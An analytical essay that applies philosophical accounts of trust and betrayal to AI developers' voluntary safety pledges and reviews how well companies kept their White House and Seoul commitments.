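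Hawley's best reply is to the case of Ash, a funded athlete. She distinguishes commitments from determined intentions, and Ash has expressed his determination to win without undertaking anything to anybody. Tallant sees no reason to reinterpret Ash's words except to save Hawley's theory, and adds that a funded athlete's role requires him to win. But the role can't require this of all eight finalists, since only one can win. A chief executive who says "we are committed to safety" may also be expressing determination rather than making a pledge, and Hawley's distinction helps to separate the two.

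The detective case is harder for Hawley. She can't reply that Smith made his commitment to someone else, because she thinks a parent can trust a daughter's friend to drive her home from a party, even if the friend promised only the daughter. The public needs a similar principle if it is to trust a pledge that a developer made to a government. But a rival company might also rely on the pledge, by timing its own launch for the weeks when the developer has promised to be testing. If the developer breaks its word, it may betray the public, but the rival seems more like Alice. The difference is presumably that the developer made the pledge for the public's sake, a condition that Hawley's definition doesn't include.

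In place of commitment, Tallant proposes that you trust someone to do something if you believe that they ought to do it and would do it if you called on them. Hilary therefore trusts the online shop, and Elizabeth has stopped trusting the delivery company. "Ought" can be moral, as when someone has made a promise, or predictive, as in "the ladder ought to take your weight". Alice trusted Smith only in the predictive sense. Tallant argues that whether trust is appropriate in the Wild West is a separate question from whether anyone there trusts. A traveller who believes that strangers ought not to shoot each other, and that the stranger he meets won't, trusts that stranger whether or not the trust is appropriate.

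The proposal suits members of the public who have never read a pledge, because they can trust a developer to do what it ought to, whether or not it has promised to. But it is less useful for judging when a complaint of betrayal is fair. For example, someone might believe that a developer ought to publish its model weights, and confidently expect it to, even though the company has always said it won't.

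Tallant's definition of distrust is less convincing. On this view, you distrust someone if you believe that they ought to do something and that it is unclear whether they would. Marcy has told Jack that she will lie about having poisoned Sam. Jack is certain she will, so Tallant says he doesn't distrust her. By the same reasoning, someone certain that a developer would break its pledge would not distrust it, which is hard to believe. A better explanation of Jack's case may be that Marcy told him what she was going to do, whereas the developer has given no such warning.

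### Motives and relationships

Jones would also object that if trustworthiness only requires people to keep their commitments, as Hawley's account holds, it looks much like reliability. Hawley acknowledged this objection. Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, illustrates it with Charlie, who keeps John's secret only because John is rich and well-connected, while John thinks they are close friends. Another example is Renfield, who serves Count Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality. Kelsall stipulates that nothing can defeat these motives, so Renfield is more reliable than a good but fallible friend like Van Helsing. On Hawley's account, he also seems more trustworthy.

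Kelsall defends her by arguing that people always trust each other within some relationship, which determines which motives matter. John trusts Charlie *as a friend*, and friends are supposed to act out of goodwill, so Charlie fails him even though he keeps the secret. A beggar who trusts a devout Christian to keep her vow of charity expects her to act from religious duty, whether or not she likes him. Dracula trusts Renfield as a minion. Kelsall accepts that Renfield is a more trustworthy minion than Van Helsing is a friend, but thinks that trust between friends is of better quality, and usually more durable, because it doesn't depend on keeping anyone afraid.

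Kelsall's example of a politician's promise is closer to a safety pledge. The politician promises to legalize gay marriage just to improve her reputation, and drops the idea once elected. Kelsall thinks the politician has betrayed the voters, because she encouraged them to count on her. A developer that made a pledge for publicity could likewise betray people by breaking it, and its reason for making the pledge would not excuse it.

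It is less obvious what people trust a developer *as*. If they trust it as a supplier, much as Elizabeth trusted the delivery company, they can't complain that it keeps its pledges for money, but if it has presented itself as a guardian of the public, they can expect it to care about the public for the public's own sake. Kelsall's defence therefore turns the argument about motives into one about what sort of relationship the developer has invited, which people can at least investigate by reading what the company says about itself.

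*Demoralising Trust* uses "commitment" differently, to mean devotion to a goal, a value or another person. On this view, when we trust people, we expect this devotion to motivate them. That devotion can fade without anyone doing wrong, and the disappointment may then hurt as much as a betrayal even though nobody is to blame. For example, a scientist who joined a company to make its models safe might honestly come to believe that speed matters more, and disappoint everyone who trusted her.

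### Invitations and plans

Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* also separates disappointment from betrayal, but it uses "disappointed" in a technical sense. If A trusts B to do something and B doesn't do it, B disappoints A's trust, whatever the reason and however A feels. B betrays that trust by failing to live up to the understanding it rested on.

Hinchman thinks that "A does X through trust in B" is more basic than "A trusts B to do X". In the first, the truster is the one who acts. Suppose B promises to do the grilling at a picnic, and A buys the meat. Buying it would make no sense if nobody was going to cook it, so B's promise gives A a reason to go ahead if B is worthy of trust. Hinchman calls this a planning reason. It is enough for A to rest assured that B will manage the picnic, without taking any visible step.

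An assurance gives people a reason to act through mutual understanding, whereas dark clouds give them a reason to change their plans only because they are evidence of rain. When B assures A of something, she invites him to treat her as a source of reasons, and takes on an obligation by doing so. To trust B, A doesn't need positive evidence that she is reliable, as long as he would stop relying on her if he found evidence that she wasn't. So someone who believes a developer's pledge only after studying the company's record is, in Hinchman's terms, relying on the company rather than trusting it. A regulator would probably be wise to study the record first too.

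His central example adapts one of David Hume's. Ben has promised to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, who are away on urgent business. Locusts then swarm Ben's farm and Albert's farm next door. Ben fights the locusts and harvests nothing for anyone. He has a good excuse for failing Andrew, who lives farther away, but still owes him an apology. He owes Albert only an explanation, because harvesting Albert's crops during the swarm would have damaged them more than leaving them alone, and if Ben had not fought the locusts, Albert would have had to hire someone else to do it or perhaps come home. Ben has disappointed both friends but has stayed faithful to his promise to Albert.

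Hinchman contrasts this fidelity with rigid performance. Someone who promised to grill at a picnic and insists on doing it in a thunderstorm has not understood the promise. He argues that in such cases the obligation lapses without the promiser having to ask to be let off. Jones would more naturally say that something had outweighed the obligation. Hinchman's view is close to Shemmer's principle that a trustee should do what the truster would have wanted.

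A company could abuse this idea by claiming that any pledge that had become expensive to keep had also lost its point. Hinchman answers that misreading a promise is itself a way to betray it. His example is a cook from the American South who doesn't grill because the temperature is near freezing, unaware that people in the North regularly grill in such cold. She bears no ill will and may not deserve resentment, but she has still betrayed the trust of the people waiting for lunch. Good faith would therefore not clear a developer of betrayal if it misread its own pledge.

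### Four outcomes

These ideas suggest asking, for any pledge, whether the developer did what it said and whether it honoured the understanding behind the pledge.

| | It honoured the understanding | It did not honour the understanding |
|---|---|---|
| It did what it said | It pledged to tell customers within a day if anyone stole its model weights. Thieves copy them, and by evening customers know what the thieves took and what to do about it. | It pledged to notify hospitals before loosening the safety filters on their model. It emails them at 2 a.m. and loosens the filters at 3 a.m. |
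| It did not do what it said | It pledged to publish every safety test result. One result is a usable recipe for a nerve agent, so it withholds that page and explains why. | It pledged not to release a model until outside reviewers had finished. A rival launches, and it releases the model halfway through the review. |

The company did not disappoint the hospitals' trust, because it gave them notice, but it still betrayed that trust. The hospitals wanted notice so that they could prepare, and nobody can prepare in an hour in the middle of the night. Withholding the page on the nerve agent disappointed people's trust but did not betray it, because they wanted the test results in order to be safer, and hardly any of them would have wanted that page. If the company also withheld a result that was merely embarrassing, it could not justify this on safety grounds, and it would have betrayed them.

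Hinchman would also find a betrayal where someone does the right thing only under coercion. Suppose the developer gives the hospitals a month's notice only because a judge has ordered it to. On Hawley's account, the developer has met its commitment. The hospitals would be unwise to rely on it for such notice again without a court order, which supports Hinchman's verdict, though that verdict may seem harsh given that they received the notice this time.

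He applies a similar test to what people say. Someone who tells you the truth by a lucky guess has betrayed your trust. A developer that declared a model safe without testing it properly would also have betrayed your trust, even if it turned out to be right.

### One pledge, three endings

Suppose a developer pledges that outside biologists will examine each new model before release, to check whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The pledge might end in any of these ways.

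| What happens | Jones | Hawley | Hinchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws it with six months' notice, before anyone has acted on it | No failure, if people can stop counting on it in time | A broken commitment, unless the terms allowed withdrawal | A betrayal, unless the shared understanding allowed withdrawal or the pledge had lost its point |
| It withdraws it after a health ministry has closed its own testing laboratory | A failure, unless it had an even more compelling reason | The same breach, with worse consequences | A betrayal, if the pledge invited plans of that kind |
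| It keeps the wording, but gives the biologists one afternoon | A failure, since people were counting on a real examination | A breach only if the commitment went beyond the wording | A betrayal, even if the developer misread its pledge honestly |

These verdicts are inferences from the three accounts. With the six months' notice, Jones would ask whether anyone will still depend on the examinations when they stop. For Hawley, the verdict would depend on the pledge's terms. If the pledge was to hold "while this policy is in force", the company has kept it. If it covered "every model we release", notice alone doesn't cancel it, just as losing interest in a party doesn't cancel an accepted invitation. A guest can ask the host to release him, but a company that has made a promise to the public has nobody to ask. For Hinchman, it would matter why the company withdrew. If a government laboratory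 had begun examining every model thoroughly, the pledge might no longer serve a purpose, and the company would need nobody's permission to stop. He would also hesitate to accept that nobody had acted on the pledge, since people who merely rested assured were already planning through trust.

Jones and Hawley disagree most sharply about the ministry's case if the company never made a pledge. Suppose the company had been paying biologists for years, and the ministry closed its laboratory because it assumed that they would keep coming. Hawley could say that the ministry made the same mistake as the person who expected a colleague to remind him about a meeting. On Jones's account, a trustworthy company that knew about the closure would treat the ministry's dependence as a compelling reason to continue, and a richly trustworthy one would have warned the ministry not to count on it. The verdict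 would therefore depend largely on what the company knew and said before the laboratory closed. If one of its managers had welcomed the closure and offered to help, even Hawley could find an implicit commitment. If the company had said in writing that the examinations might stop at any time, Jones would find much less fault with it.

Hawley's verdict on the single afternoon is the least certain, because she allows implicit commitments but doesn't share Hinchman's distinction between fidelity and rigid performance. She would probably say that a promise of an examination includes a commitment to allow enough time for one. The company's internal emails might show what sort of failure it was. If its managers believed an afternoon was enough, they were incompetent, and they could fix that by asking a biologist. If they knew the work took three weeks, they understood what people were counting on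 and decided to provide something else.

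## Can a company be trusted, or only relied on?

Hawley's idea of a commitment applies easily to companies, since they make promises and sign contracts. But in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley doubts that the difference between trust and reliance matters much for them. Trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed, and perhaps it makes as little sense to feel betrayed by a company as by a leaking tent.

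She asks what we would lose if we called companies only reliable or unreliable, and tentatively answers that we would lose very little. She doesn't try to prove that companies can't be trustworthy, but on her view anyone who wants to call them trustworthy or untrustworthy as well would have to show why. She argues separately about what organisations tell us and about our resentment when they let us down.

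### What organisations tell us

When a friend tells you that the last train leaves at eleven, she takes responsibility for that being true. Some philosophers, including Hinchman, think this gives you a special reason to believe her, on top of any evidence that she is usually right about trains. Richard Moran argues for this view by pointing out that speakers choose their words. If your friend's words were only evidence of what she believes, you should be suspicious of them, because she arranged that evidence for you to find. Moran's answer is that you have a reason to believe her because she stands behind what she says.

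Hawley replies that this argument is much weaker for organisations. An organisation's internal mechanisms produce its statements, and we can ask how reliably they produce true ones, as we would with a complicated measuring instrument. Hinchman also points out that we can insult people by refusing to believe them. But refusing to believe a company insults nobody, unless it is a way of insulting the staff. A spokesperson doesn't vouch for the statement she reads out either, because her job is to speak on the organisation's behalf.

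If a developer reports that its new model can't help anyone break into a bank's computers, then on Hawley's view a reader should ask who ran the tests, who could edit the draft report, and whether anyone would have lost a bonus for reporting bad results. These questions are sensible whether or not a company can make a promise.

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, objects that some organisations do choose their words. Suppose you hear that a factory in your town is polluting the water. You could read the owner's public statements about the environment and take it at its word, study the evidence it gave the regulator, or test the waste water yourself. The company can word a statement to mislead you, but its wording doesn't change what is in the water. Similarly, people who want to know whether a model is safe can read the announcement, study the developer's test results or run their own tests.

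Bennett adds that people often can't check the evidence. Few readers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have the time or expertise to go through all the research it cites. He thinks it would be hard to explain why they should believe the panel's conclusions if they couldn't take its word for them.

He is right that companies, unlike measuring instruments, can set out to mislead. The climate panel is a less convincing example, because a reader who can't follow the research may still know that outside experts review the panel's drafts, which is evidence about the panel's reliability. Hawley could also accept the factory example and say that some organisations contain mechanisms for deceiving people, which is useful to know when deciding whether to rely on them.

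### Whom to resent

P. F. Strawson coined the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude and similar feelings, which he took to be responses to other people's good or ill will. Hawley accepts that many of us resent companies. If companies can't be untrustworthy, she says, this resentment is misplaced, but we can easily redirect it to the people who designed, ran or regulated the organisation. We needn't know who they are, just as you can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door without knowing who did it. You feel quite differently about the wind that blew litter into your garden.

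Sometimes everyone in an organisation does their job well and the job is to mislead people, as may happen at a lobbying group. Hawley says we can then resent whoever created the group or kept it going. If there is nobody to blame, we can still be angry about living in a society where such things happen.

Hawley also asks why we need the word "trustworthy". Individuals are allowed to be unreliable in most respects, so we need a word for the respects in which they aren't. For example, the noise of children leaving the school next door reminds her to take a lunch break, but the headteacher doesn't owe her that reminder. Hawley says institutions, or at least *public* ones, are different because we can require them to be reliable in whatever respects matter to us.

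That qualification matters a great deal for AI developers, most of which are private companies. People can't require a private company to do everything they would find useful. Critics who complain that a developer released a model too early have to show that it owed someone a delay, and a record of early releases doesn't show that. One could use Hawley's own account of commitments to say what a company owes people while still denying that the company can betray them.

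In *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022) argue from survey data that people trust banks rather than just rely on them. Tallant is the critic of Hawley's definitions who proposed that trust is about what ought to happen. Their British evidence comes from Kottasz and a different Bennett, who surveyed 1,066 people after the financial crisis. Respondents rated four statements about the banks' behaviour, such as that it made them so mad they felt about to blow up. The average anger score was 3.67 out of 5.

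In 2008, Sapienza and Zingales surveyed 1,034 American households about how much they trusted various groups. On a five-point scale, banks scored 2.95, bankers 2.60, and people in general 3.33. Pouryousefi and Tallant say that if trust in banks were just trust in bankers, the scores for banks and bankers should be about the same. They also cite interviews in which 33 bankers were asked who was responsible for the financial crisis and most often named "banks", though they admit that bankers had a motive to blame banks rather than themselves.

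The British figures show that people were angry, but it isn't clear that they were angry with banks rather than bankers, since none of the four statements mentions bankers. One is about feeling like screaming at someone or banging on an object, which leaves the target fairly open. The American figures are better evidence that people distinguish the two. But someone who thinks bankers are greedy might rely on a bank to return her savings because the government insures them.

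Hawley denied only that people need to resent companies, not that they do resent them. Pouryousefi and Tallant concede that this anger might be inappropriate, like that of a child tricked into thinking a blackboard is talking to her, but they think philosophers should take notice of it anyway. That seems fair, but a survey of how angry people are can't show that a bank is an appropriate target for anger.

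### Trust without resentment

Bennett concedes much more to Hawley about resentment. BP's negligence in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed 11 workers, and he accepts that people had good reason to be angry. But when we resent someone, we seem to demand that they feel the pain they have caused, which a company may be unable to do. We also resent people for personal slights, and BP may just have been incompetent or cutting corners. Bennett leaves the matter open because he thinks we can distinguish trusting a group from relying on it without mentioning resentment.

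A corrupt politician may rely on the anti-corruption authorities to fail, but it would be odd to say that he trusts them. Similarly, someone who disapproves of drug companies' motives may rely on those motives to produce a vaccine quickly. Bennett explains that trust involves confidence that a commitment will *motivate* the trustee. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at the pub, forgets, and then turns up because she made the same promise to someone else in your group. She has done what she said she would, but you shouldn't count it as evidence that she is trustworthy.

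A group can be trusted in this sense if it can make commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons others offer. Companies make commitments when they sign contracts, and trade unions change their plans when members argue with them. Bennett denies that trust in a group reduces to trust in individuals. People can stay confident in an institution when its staff changes, or without knowing who its staff are. They can also think well of everyone who works there and still expect the bureaucracy to defeat them.

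Pouryousefi and Tallant (2025), in *On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust*, say that on the main philosophical theories we can trust only what we can blame, so anyone who trusts a company must treat it as a moral agent. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned when it emerged that the company had misled the public about its cars' emissions, but blaming him is not the same as blaming Volkswagen. Similarly, if a class disturbs an exam next door because every child is talking moderately loudly, it would be wrong to single out one child for blame.

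Pouryousefi and Tallant discuss two ways in which a company might be a suitable target for blame. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt if its systems can serve the function that feelings serve in a person. Stephanie Collins argues that a company is a material thing with its members as parts, so it can have feelings through theirs. Pouryousefi and Tallant recommend Collins's view as a starting point but take no final position on whether companies are agents.

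Bennett's weaker requirement is probably enough for people deciding whether to count on a safety pledge. They need to know whether the company will keep its commitment when doing so becomes inconvenient, and they can investigate this without settling whether a company can feel guilt.

### How a company could treat being counted on as a reason

Jones requires more than commitment. The company would also have to treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to act. Even if companies don't have minds, they make decisions, and some considerations affect those decisions while others are never raised.

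Clark's *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness* (2024) gives the fullest account of how this could work. He thinks an organisation exists when people offer each other their reliability in following a shared way of making decisions. His example is three friends who sell art at craft fairs. One records the subject of every picture they sell, and another adds up the totals. If nobody raises the totals at a meeting, the organisation has gathered the information but hasn't considered it.

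Clark says that a trustworthy organisation must be aware of its effects on outsiders, give proper weight to its obligations to those who rely on it, and control what its members do. His view is narrower than Jones's in one way, because these obligations arise only when the organisation has invited people to rely on it, though he counts anything that others could reasonably take as an invitation.

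Suppose a developer has a model that can find flaws in the software of power stations. It tells the company that runs the electricity grid that it will wait 60 days before releasing the model, so that engineers can fix the flaws. On day 40, the developer's sales department asks to release it early. Several arrangements might help the developer give proper weight to the grid company's dependence on it.

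Clark describes "constitutional" principles, which limit what an organisation can ask of its members. The three friends agree that their work must be fun. Darren accepts this too when they hire him, so he can't demand fifteen-hour days even if they make him the boss. A developer's charter could similarly forbid anyone to release a model while people who have planned around a promised delay still need that delay. A charter that only says the developer "values safety" would give the grid company little protection.

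A board that can stop a release gives the developer control over its own conduct, but no reason to use it. If the board blocks the release because the lawyers fear a lawsuit, it is responding to the legal risk. And if nobody tells the board about the grid company, the board can't take it into account.

A developer could adopt a written decision procedure, such as a release form on which staff record who is counting on the company to wait, what it has told them, and whether they are ready. This is probably the closest a large company can come to noticing dependence routinely. The risk is that staff fill in the form and do nothing more. Clark's example of an untrustworthy organisation is London's Metropolitan Police, which offered to listen to local communities and then held meetings that led to nothing. It also publicised a strategy against violence towards women and girls without funding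 it properly.

An engineer who spoke to the grid company this morning may know that a storm has delayed the repairs, even though no form will show it. Clark counts internal whistleblowing as a way for an organisation to learn such things. He thinks complaints procedures for outsiders are only a fail-safe, because people use them after the harm has happened. He also warns that colleagues who trust each other too much may ignore evidence of wrongdoing by one of them.

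No single arrangement is enough. But suppose the charter requires the board to consider the grid company, and the board reads the form, hears from the engineer, and extends the wait to 75 days. Or suppose the board releases the model on day 50 because the grid company has finished the repairs and says so. A company that was just following a rule would have waited 60 days in both cases, but this one adjusted its conduct to what someone was counting on it to do.

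Clark says an organisation can be trustworthy even if its individual members are not, provided it can control what they do in their roles. So nobody involved needs to care much about electricity. Hawley's supporters might say such a company is only a well-built machine. But a company that changes its release date after hearing about a storm belongs with the people in Jones's contrast between people and rivers.

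Few AI developers are likely to find it easy to be trustworthy. On Clark's definition, a business needs a financial surplus to survive, so economic reasons always have a place in its decisions and can easily crowd out its obligations to those who rely on it. He thinks a business could overcome this if it made its values hard to change and its investors accepted them, but he doubts that large and powerful businesses, whose trustworthiness matters most, have done so.

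The law might ease this pressure. If it required every developer to wait for the grid company, none would lose a lead over the others by waiting.

### When the people who made the pledge leave

At the end of the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt told King Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia that he would not carry out any policy on a Jewish state in Palestine without consulting both Arabs and Jews. Roosevelt meant this as a personal commitment, and his successor, Harry Truman, abandoned the consultation within months. In Clark's view, the king had reasonably taken the president to be speaking for his government, so the episode damaged the trustworthiness of the United States and not just Roosevelt's.

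Chief executives of AI companies are in a similar position when they tell an audience what their company will never do. Clark thinks an organisation should make clear which of its leaders' commitments are personal. He also says it would be untrustworthy to present a policy as permanent if it depends on the current chief executive's opinions. If the developer's head of security is the only reason it waits for the grid company, it may stop waiting when she retires, so the grid company should find out when she plans to do so.

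If the company itself made the pledge, it is still committed after she leaves, but the motivation to keep the pledge may disappear. A charter can preserve some of that motivation, because new managers accept its terms when they take the job, as Darren did.

Departures also make it harder to redirect resentment as Hawley suggests. Suppose everyone who made the pledge has left, and their successors, who promised nothing, decide to drop it. The grid company could resent the successors for neglecting a duty that came with their jobs, or the founders for making a pledge that depended on their staying. Both complaints make sense, but each founder may have honestly expected the others to stay, and each successor may have honestly believed that the pledge had lapsed. The grid company's most natural complaint is that the developer broke its word, and Hawley's proposal doesn't allow for that complaint.

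### Trusting the assistant and trusting its developer

People may also confuse trust in a company with trust in what it makes. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* Users can trust an assistant, its developer, or both, and can ask of each whether it is competent and whether it is aligned with their values and interests. The researchers all worked for Google, which itself develops such assistants.

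Trusting an AI product is different from trusting its developer. If a developer trains a medical assistant on an Internet forum where non-experts discuss their ailments, it may give unsafe advice that the developer never intended. A holiday assistant may work exactly as its developer wants and still steer users towards hotels that have paid to be recommended. More testing might fix the medical assistant, but the problem with the holiday assistant is the developer's aims. A good experience with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the company behind it will keep a promise to delay the next one.

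Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant without motives can't truly betray anyone. They also discuss an alternative to trust that some philosophers call confidence. A patient who knows nothing about hospital staff's motives may still be confident of good treatment because of professional standards and the law. By this reasoning, people who can't judge a company's motives should ask for guarantees that reduce their need to trust it. This is close to Hawley's position and is good advice for anyone whose interests conflict with the company's.

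### If Hawley is right

Most practical questions about safety pledges survive if we speak only of reliability, though some of them change.

| Question about trust | As a question about reliability | What the new question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer kept its pledges? | How often has it done what it said, and in which domains? | Very little |
| How can outsiders tell whether to trust it? | What evidence predicts its conduct? | Very little |
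| Did it hold back a model because people were counting on it? | Would it hold back again if its incentives changed? | Whether their dependence mattered to it at all |
| Did it keep the wording of a pledge but miss the point? | Is it reliable at what people need? | Whether it had undertaken to do that |
| Did it break trust by rewriting a pledge? | How long do its pledges usually last? | Whether anyone was entitled to the old one |

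Hawley notes that reliability is always reliability at something. She relies on her dog to behave sensibly in public, but not to stay off the furniture. Likewise, a developer might reliably publish safety reports but consistently fail to tell anyone whether its models are safe. Its record can show how well it does each, but which of them it owed the public depends on what it promised and what people could reasonably take that promise to mean.

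Someone who learns that a developer rewrites its pledges after about eighteen months knows how far ahead to plan, but still doesn't know whether the developer owes anything to people who planned further ahead.

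## How well have developers kept their pledges, domain by domain?

Developers have made enough pledges for researchers to assess how well they keep them. The first major set came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

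### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. One asks whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as employees who might steal a model. They answered all 30 for each of the sixteen companies, using only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

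OpenAI scored highest, with 25 marks out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The average score was between 52% and 54%, depending on the version of the paper. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Adding up the researchers' answers for those six gives the following marks. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do.

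| Commitment | Marks available | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
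| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

The sixteen companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That figure overstates their performance, because companies automatically got all four points if their flagship models produce neither. They averaged about 53% on information sharing and 34% on rewards for outsiders.

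Companies scored lowest, on average, for securing model weights. The published paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference matches the three marks Palantir received by default in the researchers' table because it didn't appear to be a frontier developer. Without those marks, the sixteen companies earned 8 out of a possible 48.

Some of the commitments were so vague that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, largely because of the commitments' wording. One commitment mentions "protecting children" without saying how. Meta got credit for this by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues explain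 that they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta could add that encryption protects privacy, which the same sentence of the commitments also promises to advance.

It was unclear which models the companies' promises covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company some way behind its rivals could sign it and have no obligations for its next model. In September, the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

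### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic scored 24 and Google 23, but judging their trustworthiness by these totals alone would miss how much they differ by domain. On the first four commitments in the table, which deal with testing, sharing information and security, Anthropic earned 11 of the 12 marks and Google 7. On the other four, Anthropic earned 13 of the 18 marks and Google 16.

Suppose that at the end of 2024 a government office was deciding whether it could count on seeing new models before their release. Anthropic had signed a memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to its models. The researchers found no similar lasting arrangement at Google, so the office would have had much better grounds for counting on Anthropic than on Google.

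Suppose a school district wanted help teaching children about AI. Google had announced funding for AI curricula. Anthropic offered courses on using its own model, Claude, but the researchers decided these courses were not aimed at students or workers in general. The district would have done better with Google, but it would not have learned this from either company's total.

The totals are close because strengths in one domain make up for weaknesses in another. A company can lose three marks by leaving its model weights unguarded and regain them with a climate project, some free courses and a campaign to explain AI to the public. Anyone worried about theft would find that an odd trade-off. Amazon and Meta tied on 20, although Amazon had described how it secured its weights and Meta scored zero for that commitment.

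Anthropic's narrow lead also depends on the four marks it got automatically because it makes no audio or image models. Without them it scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, the same percentage as Google's 23 out of 30. The rows of the table are more useful than the totals, because each row is roughly a domain in Jones's sense, while a total can only be used to answer "Do you trust this company?", a question with no good answer.

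### Silence and failure

A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it, so Google's one mark out of three for security doesn't show that it guards its weights badly. The researchers gave Google nothing for cybersecurity because they found no information about how it protected the weights of its Gemini models. IBM sells insider-threat detection to clients and may well use it on its own models, but it got no mark for this because it doesn't clearly say that it does.

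Wang and colleagues accept that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing that it had. They reply that the companies made high-profile public promises and say they believe in transparency, so it is fair to judge them by what they disclose. Judging them this way also leaves each company in control of its own score. Wang and colleagues admit that a full account of a company's defences might weaken those defences. But for each security question, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

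The reply works well for small disclosures. Anthropic got its mark for insider threats because a published policy indicates that it has an insider-threat programme, and a thief learns very little from that. This shows that the other companies could have said as much, but not that they have no such programme.

Trust can be fitting without being warranted. If IBM guards its weights well without publicizing it, then trusting IBM to do so is fitting, but it isn't warranted for outsiders who know only what IBM has published, because they lack good grounds for it. A low score on disclosure is a reason to withhold trust, but a much weaker reason to actively distrust a company, let alone accuse it of breaking its word.

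Disclosure can mislead in the other direction too, since the researchers had to take the companies' statements as true. They did reject some claims, however. Meta said it had kept the commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting, and gave marks for information sharing only if a company shared more than it told the public. Meta's reading isn't absurd, since governments can read what it publishes. But companies are least likely to publish the most sensitive findings about a dangerous model, which are the findings other developers and governments most need.

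The researchers praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what the company has done about it. Critics can see from the page exactly what Anthropic thinks it promised, though the page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept every commitment.

### Which pledges were easy to keep

Every company earned a mark for reporting what its models can do. This was the only question on which every company scored because of what it had published about its own products. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which seems right, since most companies would advertise their models' abilities without a promise to the White House. No company got the mark for helping citizens to understand AI. Microsoft came close with a series featuring the comedian Trevor Noah, but the researchers ruled that a one-off didn't count.

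The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The first group had two more months to publish things, but both groups had at least fifteen months before the scoring, so the researchers doubt that time explains the gap. They suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

If so, a good part of the high scores may reflect what those companies would have done anyway. They would be like Kant before he knew that his neighbours were setting their clocks by him. The researchers recommend that companies report what they have done about a commitment six months after making it, partly to show whether it changed anything. That would help, although a company could still have changed its conduct for good publicity.

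### The Seoul commitments

The pledges companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more specific. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

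The sixteen original signatories were more international than the White House signatories. About a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from nine of the sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. A tenth, xAI, had published a draft. Its final version, linked in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is dated 20 August 2025, about six months after the deadline.

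The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and none of these six was among them. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline. These are about the clearest broken promises in the record, because the companies had agreed to publish a document by a certain date and outsiders can easily check whether it exists.

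The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced in the week after the Paris summit that companies had fallen short of their Seoul promises. In its press release, the group criticized companies that enjoy "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. This is the trouble with esteem as a motive, as Jones described it, because a company gets much of the credit on the day it signs.

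Publishing on time was also only part of the pledge. Cohere met the deadline with a framework in which METR found no conditions for halting anything, while xAI's framework was late but included some conditions for halting a release. A count of frameworks published on time would put Cohere ahead of xAI, but their contents might not justify that ranking.

The timing of the frameworks is a little evidence of whether the pledge made a difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, months before Seoul, so pledging to publish one required nothing new of them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. They seem much more likely to have acted because they had said they would. The dates can't show whether they did it for the people who were counting on them or to avoid embarrassment at the Paris summit.

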